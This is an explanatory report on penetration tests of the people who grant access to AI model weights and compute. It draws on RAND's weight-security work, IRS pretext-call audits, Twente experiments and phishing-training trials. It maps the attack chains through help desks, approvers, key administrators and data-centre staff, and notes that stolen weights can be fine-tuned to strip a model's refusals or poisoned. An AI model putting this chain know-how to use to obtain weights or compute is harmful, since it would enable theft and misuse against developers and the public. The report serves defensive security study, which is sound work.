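# What penetration testing shows about human gatekeepers of model weights and compute

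## Who controls access to weights and compute, and how they are tested

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Compute is the chips, clusters and cloud accounts that developers use to train and run models. AI companies protect both with encryption, login systems and locked buildings. People must be able to give others access through each of these protections, because employees lose passwords, change teams and need access at short notice, and machines need repair. A gatekeeper is a person who can grant, restore or approve access to weights or compute, such as a help-desk agent, an engineer who approves permissions, a guard or a cloud provider's support worker.

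Security testers make false requests to gatekeepers, with the employer's permission, and count who complies. Almost all published results come from organisations that do not build AI models, and how far they apply to AI developers is open to dispute.

### Why anyone would steal weights or compute

The case for guarding weights rests on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites figures of $78 million for OpenAI to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google to train Gemini Ultra. Running a language model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief still needs chips, some knowledge of the model's architecture and some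 engineering skill, but none of these comes near the cost of training.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that nobody monitors the queries once the model runs on the thief's own machines, and that further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. Nevo also addressed the objection that a stolen model will soon be out of date. The objection has some force for competition between countries, though a theft might still save years of work, but little for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears.

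An AI company's other secrets are less immediately useful to a thief than its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up on protecting research techniques, that a stolen weights file works at once, while a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

Tampering with weights is a separate danger that requires no theft. Altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's outputs wrong or even dangerous, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*. RAND set tampering aside to concentrate on theft, but many of the people who control permission to read a file also control permission to overwrite it.

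Compute is itself worth stealing. RAND describes a campaign in which attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a software framework that many AI companies use, to mine cryptocurrency on their victims' machines. The same flaws exposed models and sensitive data. These attackers did not need to deceive anyone, but a caller who used a false identity to get an account with enough privileges on those machines would have had similar opportunities.

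### From an engineer's message to a copy of the weights

Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes to the help desk after losing the device needed to complete a login. The engineer also needs the weights of an unreleased model for an experiment. Such a request typically passes through several people, any of whom could wrongly approve it, though companies arrange the steps differently and small ones merge several of them.

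The first gatekeeper is the help-desk agent, who has to decide whether the person writing in really is the engineer and, if so, issues a new login. RAND warns that these recovery processes, for people who have forgotten a password or lost a security key, often get less attention than the main login and offer weaker protection. An agent who approves an impostor lets them log in as the engineer and open everything the engineer can.

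Next the engineer's manager confirms that the work needs the weights. The manager probably knows the engineer well but may see only a message from the engineer's account. An approver, perhaps the head of the team that owns the model, then grants the permission, often for a limited time. OpenAI issues temporary permissions to its researchers through a tool named AccessManager, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. The approver may believe a false reason, or approve one request among dozens without checking it carefully.

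Permission to open the storage does not give an engineer a readable copy, because the file is encrypted. An administrator of the storage or of the key-management system must also let the engineer's account use the decryption key. A few people can bypass the ordinary procedure altogether. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain individuals may have "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance, sometimes to all the relevant encryption keys. Some of them work in legal departments, where staff may have little technical knowledge. RAND also notes that an attacker might deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting staff to set a safeguard aside in their hurry to repair it.

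Cloud and data-centre staff can make all the earlier decisions irrelevant. A cloud provider's support staff may be able to return control of an account to someone who claims to own it, and data-centre staff can admit a visitor to the server room. Cleaners and repair crews also enter sensitive rooms. RAND cites a case at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London where attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type. Encryption only partly protects against such intruders, because a planted device can capture the password when a legitimate user next enters it.

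Each decision in a chain like this depends on the earlier ones, so the chain is weaker than a series of independent checks. Once the help desk has restored the login to the wrong person, the manager and the approver receive a request from a genuine account, and the administrator sees a genuine approval attached to it. Each has less reason for suspicion than the one before. An attacker may also find copies of the weights that have fewer gatekeepers, or none. Training software saves intermediate versions, researchers make temporary copies, and RAND warns that the security team may not know that some of these exist.

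### The same request for a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of connected machines that work on one job together. To use one, an engineer needs the help desk to issue a login, a manager to approve the spending, someone to approve a share of the machines, and an administrator to give the account permission to start jobs. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's support staff may raise the limit on how many it can use. Data-centre staff have physical access to the machines. These are largely the same kinds of gatekeepers who control access to weights, but wrongly approving a request for compute has different consequences.

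The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. RAND counts the file's size among the defender's advantages because a large transfer is easier to notice or prevent. Compute can be misused without a large transfer, and an alarm set for large transfers would not detect that misuse. An intruder with permission to start jobs can mine cryptocurrency or train their own model. With somewhat wider permissions, the intruder can run the company's model on the company's own machines and take only the answers, or change a few lines of a training run's code to alter the resulting weights.

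### The deceived gatekeeper and the insider

Social engineering attacks work by deceiving people. *Social engineering*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password. Gatekeepers face a broader threat, because an approver can be tricked into granting a request without revealing anything.

Pretexting is the use of a false identity or story to get another person to do something. MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains a public catalogue of attack patterns, calls pretexting by telephone the most common social engineering attack. It lists fellow employees and computer technicians as effective disguises, and help desks as effective targets. MITRE also rates the typical severity of such attacks as low, which may be fair for a call that extracts an extension number but seems too low for one that ends with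 a new login to an administrator's account.

Phishing uses a deceptive message to make the reader click, log in or run something. Voice phishing is done by telephone and overlaps heavily with pretexting, since the caller nearly always has a cover story. Some attackers send the same message to thousands of people, while others use spearphishing, which tailors the message to a particular person or organisation. According to RAND, spearphishing alone was enough for the 2022 breach of Uber. The intruder also used social engineering to get past a second login check in an authentication app.

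A penetration test is an authorised attempt to get past an organisation's defences. A red-team engagement is a longer test that imitates a particular attacker's aims and methods. The difference affects what one can conclude from the results. A phishing test on 5,000 employees measures the share who fall for it, but a red team that talks its way into a building once shows only that it was possible to get past that guard on that day, not how often guards fail.

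An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether bribed, planted, coerced or self-motivated. A deceived help-desk agent is not an insider in this sense, because they believe the request is genuine and would refuse it if they knew the truth, while a bribed agent knows something is wrong and agrees anyway. Calling the supposed requester back on a number already on file can stop the deception, but it does nothing about an agent who has taken a bribe. Similarly, a phishing test doesn't measure how many employees would accept one.

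Real cases can combine deception with bribery or coercion. RAND observes that a foreign state's recruiter need not admit to being one and can pose as anybody, choosing a story that suits the employee's convictions, such as that AI companies ought to be more open. Payment may be disguised as a fee for trying out a product. Extortion can start with a small favour that the employee thinks is harmless, which the attacker later uses as a threat, so an employee who was first deceived is then coerced. The classification of such a case depends on what the gatekeeper knew when they agreed.

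### Attack vectors, attacker classes and security levels

Much of the common vocabulary for these threats comes from the 2024 RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior or security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Most are technical, ranging from unpatched software to a computer's electrical emissions. The vectors that involve gatekeepers are spread across several categories. Social engineering is listed under credential theft, false visitors under physical access, and bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates under human intelligence.

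RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each class. The table gives the definitions in shortened form, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

| Attacker class | Size of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
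| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
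| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

A system at a given level can likely stop most attackers of the matching class. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations, and RAND considered that level out of reach in 2024. Each level is a set of measures. At SL3 and above, these include limits on how many people may have access and a requirement that a second person approve certain changes.

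This framework gives names and orders of magnitude but no failure rates. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic protections. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual centre of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about credential theft, which includes social engineering, but differed widely about physical intrusion and recruiting insiders.

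The 2026 follow-up drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the attack surface "human-centered", and their experts rated social engineering as feasible even for OC1, a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000. They attributed this mainly to failures by the defender's people and procedures, which an attacker can exploit without much technical skill. The study concerned research techniques, which can leak in a conversation, so the finding does not necessarily apply to weights. The feasibility rating is also a judgement, which covert tests can check.

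### What a test counts

The failure rate of a test is the share of tested people who do what the tester wanted, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which act the tester counted. In a phishing test, the least serious act is clicking a link, which shows that the message was believable and may or may not do harm by itself. Entering credentials (a username and password) on the tester's fake login page is more serious, and can't be more common than clicking if the link is the only way to reach the page. In a telephone or in-person test, the tester usually counts access granted, such as when an agent resets a password, an approver consents or a guard opens a door. A tester who gains access this way has completed at least one step of a real intrusion.

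Testers can also measure the report rate, which is the share of tested people who tell the security team about the attempt. It can't be calculated from the failure rate, because some people both fail and report, and others do neither. In an invented test of 1,000 employees, 120 click, 40 enter a password and 150 report the message, 30 of them after clicking. The failure rate is 12% for clicks and 4% for passwords, the report rate is 15%, and 760 people neither click nor report. A company that looked only at clicks would not learn how soon its security team would hear of an attack.

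Failure rates also depend on what is counted and how hard the test is. The share of employees who click at least once in a year of monthly tests will normally exceed the share who click on any one message. A telephone tester may or may not include unanswered calls in the total. Clever messages fool more people than crude ones, so a fall in the failure rate between two tests may have occurred because the second message was easier to spot.

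### At least one failure among many people

An attacker often needs only one person to comply. If each of *n* people complies with probability *p*, each refuses with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, all of them refuse with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

If each of 20 people has a 10% failure rate, the chance that at least one complies is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). At a failure rate of 1%, the chance falls to about 18% (1 − 0.99^20), which is still considerable. At that rate, 69 people are enough to make a failure more likely than not. Keeping the risk among 20 people to 5% would require each person to fail no more than about once in 390 attempts.

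Nevo used the same arithmetic for insiders in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. If a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees and lets them all read the weights, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36% (Nevo said 37%), so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. The 98% is an assumption. Nevo thought it generous and doubted that the head of any AI company knows 50 people that well.

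Independence rarely holds exactly. Suppose that a message fools 20% of people on days when it fits the office news and nobody on other days, and that both kinds of day are equally common. The average failure rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one failure among 20 people falls from 88% to 49%, because failures cluster on the same days. Warnings between colleagues also lower this chance. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally easy to fool. When people differ, it underestimates the chance of a failure. If 18 of the 20 never comply and two always do, the average is again 10%, but a failure is certain, and an attacker who can identify those two can ignore the others.

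For some attacks, it is better to treat *n* as the number of attempts rather than the number of people. If a caller can ring a help desk again and reach a different agent, they get another chance unless the first agent has raised the alarm. The calculation changes when an action needs two approvals, because both people must fail for the attack to succeed.

The same formula applies to reporting, where it favours the defender. If each of 20 recipients has a 20% chance of reporting a phishing message, the chance that at least one reports it is about 99%. In a company of 1,000 people with a failure rate of 1%, somebody will almost certainly fail. Halving the rate to 0.5% still leaves the chance above 99%, so further training may help the company less than hearing of the attack within minutes. After an early report, the security team can disable the account, block the false login page and warn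 everyone else. This may stop an intruder who has a password but has not yet reached the weights, or who has just begun a transfer that takes hours.

Early reporting helps much less when an attacker calls a single help-desk agent, because only that agent can report the call, and an agent who has been deceived believes the request was genuine. Reporting also comes too late when the attacker can do the damage before anyone responds, as might happen if changing a training job takes only a few minutes. Against attacks like these, the failure rate of the person who takes the call matters more than the report rate of the whole staff.

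## How often staff give way to false callers and visitors

Email phishing trials can cover thousands of employees at once, but pretexting by telephone or in person usually requires a human tester to call or visit each target. The published counts therefore come from a handful of studies, most with about 100 people or fewer. The share who complied ranges from 9% to 95%, but the studies differ so much in who asked for what that an average would mean little.

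### Nurses and an unknown doctor

The oldest of these studies is also one of the closest to a gatekeeper's work, because hospital nurses control access to drugs under written rules. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment in which a man telephoned 22 nurses and gave the name of a doctor they did not know. He told each nurse to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade nurses to act on such telephone orders. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them.

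Simply Psychology's teaching summary, *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, reports that about half of the nurses who obeyed had noticed that the dose was too high, so failure to notice the dose explains only part of the result. The nurses said afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse did not obey. A nurse who refused could expect immediate trouble, while harm to the patient was only possible.

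Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 other nurses and asked what they would do, and 31 said they would not comply. From those answers, one would have expected about 6% of nurses to obey.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, but they used Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes. The fall from 95% to 11% is too large to put down to chance, even with groups this small. But Rank and Jacobson made both changes at once, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed. Relations between nurses and doctors may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies.

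### Three rounds of calls to tax-agency staff

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is the independent auditor of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Three times in the 2000s, its testers telephoned IRS employees and claimed to be from the computer help desk. They asked the employees to help with a network problem by changing their passwords to ones the callers suggested.

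When TIGTA auditors called 100 employees in August 2001, 71 agreed to their request. In December 2004, 35 of 100 gave their username and changed their password, according to TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005). The auditors called again for a report published in 2007, and 61 of 102 complied, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2007).

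Changing the password is serious because it gives the caller a working login. The auditors noted that the agency's outer network defences would make the login harder for an outsider to use. They worried more about a disgruntled employee, who could make the same call from inside and log in as a colleague.

These employees broke clear IRS rules. Staff could not reveal a password to anyone, whatever that person's position, and had to confirm every year that they knew their security duties. Some of those who did what the caller asked in 2004 admitted they had known the rule. Others said they had not known it, or that they were willing to help in any way once the caller mentioned the help desk. Some were having network problems that day, which made the call seem genuine.

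Two of the other explanations matter more for the design of safeguards. Some employees doubted the caller and looked up the caller's name in the agency's global address book. They did not find it, because the name was invented, but they changed their passwords anyway. Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead.

The auditors called the 2004 figure an improvement of about 50% on 2001. The timing may have helped, since they made their calls in December 2004 and the IRS held its Computer Security Awareness Week from 29 November to 3 December that year. After the test, the agency warned every employee about such calls, added social engineering to its compulsory annual training and promised periodic reminders with pay statements. The failure rate in the next test, in 2007, was still 60%. CBS News' *Official* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the corrective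 actions after the earlier tests "have not been effective". That conclusion is fair, although the 2007 callers may just have been more persuasive.

The 2007 test is also the only one of these studies with a usable report rate. Eight of the 102 employees, about 8%, contacted the inspector general's office or the agency's security staff. At least 33 of the 41 who refused the caller contacted neither.

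An attacker might call three such employees in turn. If the employees' decisions were independent, applying the previous section's formula to these rates gives about a 94% chance that at least one would comply, and only about a 22% chance that at least one would report the call.

### Office keys and false technical support at Twente

Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands ran the most careful experiments. Unlike the tax auditors, they compared people who had been warned with people who had not.

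In the first experiment, described in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 testers visited 118 employees in their offices and asked for their office keys. Some employees had received a warning beforehand, consisting of a leaflet about such approaches and a small reminder. The warning clearly helped, but 17 of the 46 employees who received it (37.0%) still gave a stranger their key, compared with 45 of the 72 who did not (62.5%).

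Half of the testers also claimed some form of authority, and this had no significant effect.

In the second experiment, four bachelor students telephoned 48 researchers at the university, including doctoral candidates and associate professors. They told each one that their computer was sending out spam, then asked them to download a program from an unfamiliar website and run it. Of the 26 people in the unwarned group, 12 (46%) did so, according to *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016). Running an unknown program can be worse than revealing a password, since the program may give an attacker control of a machine on which the user is already logged in.

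Outsiders expected far lower rates. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of the Twente work, describes a survey of Dutch academic researchers in which none said they would install software for a cold caller and 3% said they would give a stranger their office key. Across all the tests, 40% of unwarned staff installed the software and 59% handed over their key. Hofling's study of nurses had found the same gap between prediction and behaviour half a century earlier. Employers will therefore probably learn very little by asking help-desk agents whether they would fall for a false caller.

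### How quickly the warning faded

The telephone experiment also tested how long a warning's effect lasts. Some departments were warned one week before the calls and others two weeks before. The warning consisted of an emailed leaflet, which explained how scammers operate and what to do, and a plastic card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents. Of the 11 people warned one week earlier, one complied (9%). Of the 11 warned two weeks earlier, six did (55%), slightly more than in the group with no warning.

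On these figures, the benefit disappeared within a week. Bullée and colleagues point out that this is faster than in some other fields, such as resuscitation training, where researchers found a marked loss of knowledge and skill after ten weeks.

After each call the researchers asked whether the person remembered the leaflet and card holder, and they counted as warned only those who did. All six people who complied in the two-week group therefore remembered the material when asked, but they apparently failed to connect it with the call. The researchers suggest that the leaflet may have been too abstract to come to mind at the right moment, or that people thought it applied to others.

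The researchers put people who had received the leaflet but could not recall it in the unwarned group. People who remember a leaflet may be more careful in general, so this grouping could make the one-week warning look better than it was. The researchers also assigned the warnings by department, so a difference between departments could be mistaken for a difference between one week and two.

The groups were also very small. The published analysis gives a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the unwarned and one-week groups, and about 2% for the gap between one week and two. But that analysis uses an approximation that is poor for groups of 11. Fisher's exact test, which is meant for small counts, gives about 6% for both gaps. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so the fading of the warning's effect is plausible but not firmly established.

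In the doctoral thesis *Experimental social engineering*, Bullée (2017) pooled the Twente results and again concluded that warnings work only in the short term. Among the 92 people telephoned, 40% of those who had not been warned complied, compared with 17.2% of those who had. The 17.2% fits 5 people out of 29, but six people in the two-week group alone had complied, so the pooled figure seems to exclude that group and cover only recent warnings. In the office-key experiment, the pooled figure for warned staff matches the 17 of 46 in the earlier paper, so it is probably the same result and not a repeat of the experiment.

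The leaflet therefore cut compliance from 40% to 17% for about a week. In the CREST summary, Bullée advises repeating the training regularly but varying the material, because repeating the same message may be useless or even counterproductive. None of these experiments tested that advice.

### Laptops, guards and covert entry

Another Twente researcher, Trajce Dimkov, studied laptop theft at two universities by combining records of real thefts with penetration tests. *Stealing for science* (2012), a press account of this research, reports that 30 of 60 attempts succeeded. Testers used cover stories to persuade cleaners, caretakers and others to help. The 50% success rate is per attempt and doesn't show how often each person gave way, since a tester might fail without meeting anyone or succeed after several people had refused.

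Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010), in *Laptop theft*, concluded that cameras and access control did little to stop thefts and that the staff's security awareness mattered most. They studied universities, where hundreds of strangers pass through the buildings every day. A data centre with a guarded entrance and few visitors could well benefit more from locks and cameras, though a caretaker who opens a door for someone with a convincing story defeats those too.

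US government auditors have repeatedly tested security guards, usually with hidden objects instead of false stories. In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) carried bomb components past contract guards at all ten federal buildings they tried. In covert tests that GAO reported in 2024, guards missed prohibited items such as a baton or pepper spray in about half of 27 attempts. Inspectors at the Department of Homeland Security run similar tests at airport checkpoints but classify the detailed results. The best-known figure, 67 failures in 70 tests, became public in 2015 through a leak to ABC News.

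Such tests measure how well guards search people and bags, which is a different skill from judging whether a visitor's story is true. A guard who misses a knife may still turn away a visitor with no appointment. The results matter to AI companies mainly because an intruder or dishonest visitor could carry in a small device, such as the keyloggers planted at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank.

### What red-team reports say about staff

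CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes accounts of some of its red-team engagements. In one from 2022, at a large operator of critical infrastructure, the team built rapport with employees by email until some accepted an invitation to an online meeting. This gave the team control of workstations at two sites, which the organisation did not detect during the engagement. In another, which CISA described in November 2024, the team got in through a remote-control program that an earlier outside tester had left behind, so it did not have to deceive anyone.

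These accounts show how, after the first mistake, an intruder moves from one employee's machine towards the systems that matter, and which technical controls get in the way. They are much less informative about how often staff refuse a false caller or visitor, because the team can choose whichever route looks easiest.

Testers in the Bank of England's CBEST programme imitate real attackers against British financial firms, and the Bank publishes summaries of the weaknesses that several firms share. These have included susceptibility to social engineering, but the summaries don't show how many people the testers approached, or how many of them complied or raised the alarm.

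### Authority, familiarity and the chance to ask someone

*On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (Bullée et al., 2018) analysed 74 successful attacks described in four books by social engineers, and found that the attackers used authority considerably more often than any other principle of persuasion. However, authority made no significant difference when testers asked for office keys.

These findings are compatible. The books describe successes, and a method can be common among successes just because attackers use it often. If attackers claim authority in 70% of their attempts and the claim makes no difference, about 70% of their successes will still involve authority. Detecting an effect requires a comparison with attempts that lacked the claim, which the Twente experiment made.

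Authority may still matter when staff expect to be penalized for refusing. Hofling's nurses expected the doctor to be angry if they refused, whereas a Dutch university employee has little to fear from refusing to give a stranger a key. If that explains the difference, a help desk's risk depends less on the title a caller claims than on how the company treats agents who have made real executives wait. This is an inference from two very different studies, and none of the experiments here varied the penalty.

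Familiarity can work for or against the attacker. Nurses who knew Valium could see that the order was wrong, but with an unfamiliar drug they had only the label and the doctor's word. A caller who seems familiar has an advantage. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, which describes a telephone phishing experiment, reports that faking the number shown on the recipient's phone was extremely effective. Coincidence can also make a caller more credible, as it did with the IRS employees who were already having network problems.

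Being able to consult a colleague probably helped the nurses in 1977, but it did not help the IRS employees whose managers told them to go ahead. One likely reason is that another nurse could also recognise an excessive dose of Valium, while the managers seem to have had only the employee's account of the call. A second opinion is most useful when the second person knows or can check something that the caller has not supplied.

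Age and sex made no difference in the Twente experiments, and in the telephone experiment it also made no difference which of the four students called. Bullée did find an effect of cultural background. These results do little to help an employer predict which people will refuse.

### Selective publication and small samples

Companies that sell penetration tests may advertise only the ones that worked, since a story about a receptionist who turned the tester away doesn't attract customers. Their anecdotes should therefore be treated with caution. The books behind the 74 attacks are an extreme case, because that collection contains no failures and so can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

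The objection applies less to the figures in this section. The tax auditors published the low result of 2004 as well as the high ones before and after it. Rank and Jacobson published a result in which nearly everyone refused, and the Twente researchers reported that authority had no effect. None of them was selling tests. But academic journals tend to prefer striking findings, and there may be unpublished experiments in which hardly anyone complied.

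Small samples are a more serious problem. The table gives a 95% range for each result, calculated by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The ranges account only for chance and assume that the people tested were a random sample of some larger group.

| Test | Act counted | Complied | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Nurse sets out to give an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug | 21 of 22 (95%) | 78–99% |
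| Rank and Jacobson, 1977 | Nurse obeys an improper order for a familiar drug, with colleagues to consult | 2 of 18 (11%) | 3–33% |
| TIGTA, 2001 | Employee agrees to change password | 71 of 100 (71%) | 61–79% |
| TIGTA, 2004 | Employee gives username and changes password | 35 of 100 (35%) | 26–45% |
| TIGTA, 2007 | Employee agrees to change password | 61 of 102 (60%) | 50–69% |
| Bullée and colleagues, no warning | Employee hands over office key | 45 of 72 (63%) | 51–73% |
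| Bullée and colleagues, warned | Employee hands over office key | 17 of 46 (37%) | 25–51% |
| Bullée and colleagues, no warning | Employee runs unknown software | 12 of 26 (46%) | 29–65% |
| Bullée and colleagues, warned one week before | Employee runs unknown software | 1 of 11 (9%) | 2–38% |
| Bullée and colleagues, warned two weeks before | Employee runs unknown software | 6 of 11 (55%) | 28–79% |

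The ranges for the two groups warned before a telephone call overlap, which is another sign of how little we can learn from 22 people. The evidence is firmer for staff who had no special warning. Their ranges start no lower than 26% in any IRS test and no lower than 29% for the two unwarned Twente groups. Keeping the risk that at least one of 20 people gives way to 5% would require a failure rate of one in 390 attempts, and chance alone can't explain the gap between that rate and those found in the tests.

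Applying any of these percentages to a whole organisation is much harder to justify. After the 2007 test, the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS* multiplied the 60% by the agency's 100,000 employees and contractors and announced that almost 60,000 were susceptible. That calculation needs a random sample, but in 2004, at least, the auditors had chosen their 100 people by judgement from 68,083, partly so that they could finish the calls within a day or two.

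Larger samples would not settle everything either. Email studies can be very large, and one company, Cofense, has sent 135 million simulated phishing messages. But *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* found that many results had limitations in control and sampling, which may explain why some of them contradict each other.

For this question, the choice of people to test is a bigger limitation than their number. In 2004 TIGTA excluded everyone in the IRS's information technology and security departments. The Twente telephone experiment excluded secretaries and support staff to avoid disrupting their work. Both therefore left out many of the employees most likely to control access to other people's accounts. The callers in both also pretended to be technical support, whereas an attacker who wants a new login pretends to be an employee and calls the help desk. Help-desk agents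 might be better at spotting a false request because they handle such requests every day, or worse because nearly all their callers are genuine and their job is to help.

The testers were also weaker than many real attackers. Twente's callers were students in their early twenties who followed a fixed script and called each person once. A criminal group can research its target first, change its story after a refusal and try someone else.

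## What phishing tests show about training

Employers who rely on staff to refuse false requests usually train them to do so. The Twente leaflets, whose effect seemed to fade within two weeks, were a weak test of training, because many companies now train their staff all year. They send simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a web page that explains the mistake and gives advice. Researchers call this embedded training, and it is based on the theory that people learn best just after an error. Many employers also require a general security course every year.

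If training makes people dependable, trained staff should fail phishing tests much less often than untrained staff who receive the same emails. Several large trials have compared the two groups. The trials used email instead of the telephone, and most participants were ordinary employees, so the exact percentages may not carry over to help-desk agents or approvers.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

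The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California that sent eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing to 19,789 employees in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

The centre assigned employees at random to five groups of about 3,950 people. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a lesson. Two of these groups got a static page, one with general advice and the other with advice about the email the person had just fallen for. The other two got interactive versions of the same lessons, with questions to answer. The fifth was a control group, whose members saw only an error page after clicking. The centre used ten emails and varied their order so that a hard email did not always arrive in the same month.

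Failing meant clicking on the link. Averaged over the ten emails, training cut the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, from nearly 14% in the control group to about 12%. With so many participants, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If 20 people receive such an email and decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks only from about 95% to 92%.

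The table shows seven of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Untrained group failed | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
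| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Few people fell for the email about a login account even without training, and training made a large relative difference to how many did. Nearly a third fell for the email about vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to that share. No type of lesson was consistently the best.

The average probably understates how much a lesson helps the person who sees it, because staff in the training groups saw one only after clicking. About 10% of all staff had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth. If roughly a third of a training group had seen a lesson by the time an average email arrived, a five-point effect on those people would be enough to produce the overall figure. That effect would be larger than the average, but still modest for an email that fools 30% of recipients.

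The results also point to a flaw in embedded training, which gives no lesson to people who pass a test, on the assumption that they don't need it. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven phishing emails and then fell for the eighth.

People who did reach a lesson mostly ignored it. Over half of all visits ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed the lesson in only 24% of visits. The completion rate was 23% on a first visit and 24% on later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the reason. Volunteers in earlier laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the material, which may explain why those studies found larger benefits.

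### Would training work if people finished it?

More encouragingly, San Diego staff who had completed at least one of their assigned interactive lessons were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had been assigned lessons but completed none. This is a relative reduction, so if 10% of those who completed none failed, about 8% of those who completed at least one would fail.

However, the centre did not choose at random who would finish the lesson. People who answer every question in a lesson they could close may be more careful or less busy than their colleagues, and might have clicked less often anyway. Ho and colleagues give a reason to think the lesson itself helped. If careful people explained the whole effect, those who finished the static pages should also have done better, but they did not.

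That argument has some force but isn't conclusive. Finishing an interactive lesson takes more effort than finishing a static page, which requires little more than scrolling down and pressing a button. Staff completed 33% of the general static lessons but only 16% of the general interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive lessons may have been more conscientious to begin with. Testing this would require a trial in which a random half of the staff finished the lesson.

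Staff who completed several static lessons were more likely to fail again, by about 18% for each extra lesson. Selection is an obvious explanation here too, because only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons.

The annual course avoids the problem of unfinished lessons, since staff must complete it. Ho and colleagues found that employees who had finished the course within the past month failed phishing tests about as often as those who were more than a year behind. If the course taught people to resist phishing and the knowledge then faded, the recently trained employees should have failed less often. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group, and a benefit that never fades would not have shown up. But such a benefit is unlikely, because other studies have found that what people learn in security courses fades within months.

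### How an easy email can look like successful training

The control group is essential because emails differ so much in difficulty. If the centre had tested only its untrained staff, with the vacation email in January and the password email in December, their failure rate would have dropped from 31% to 1.6% without any training. An email's topic is also a poor guide to its difficulty. The open enrolment and vacation policy emails both concerned staff benefits, but across all groups the first fooled 7.6% of recipients and the second 30.8%.

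A control group receives the same emails over the same period as the trained group. If the emails become easier to spot, the control group improves too, so only the difference between the groups counts as an effect of training.

The best recent evidence in favour of training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company for a year. Anyone who clicked on a simulated phishing link, downloaded an attachment or submitted personal information had to complete a short lesson before going back to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the compulsory lessons began, to an average of about 4.2% in the last three months of the year. The researchers describe this as a 52% reduction in susceptibility.

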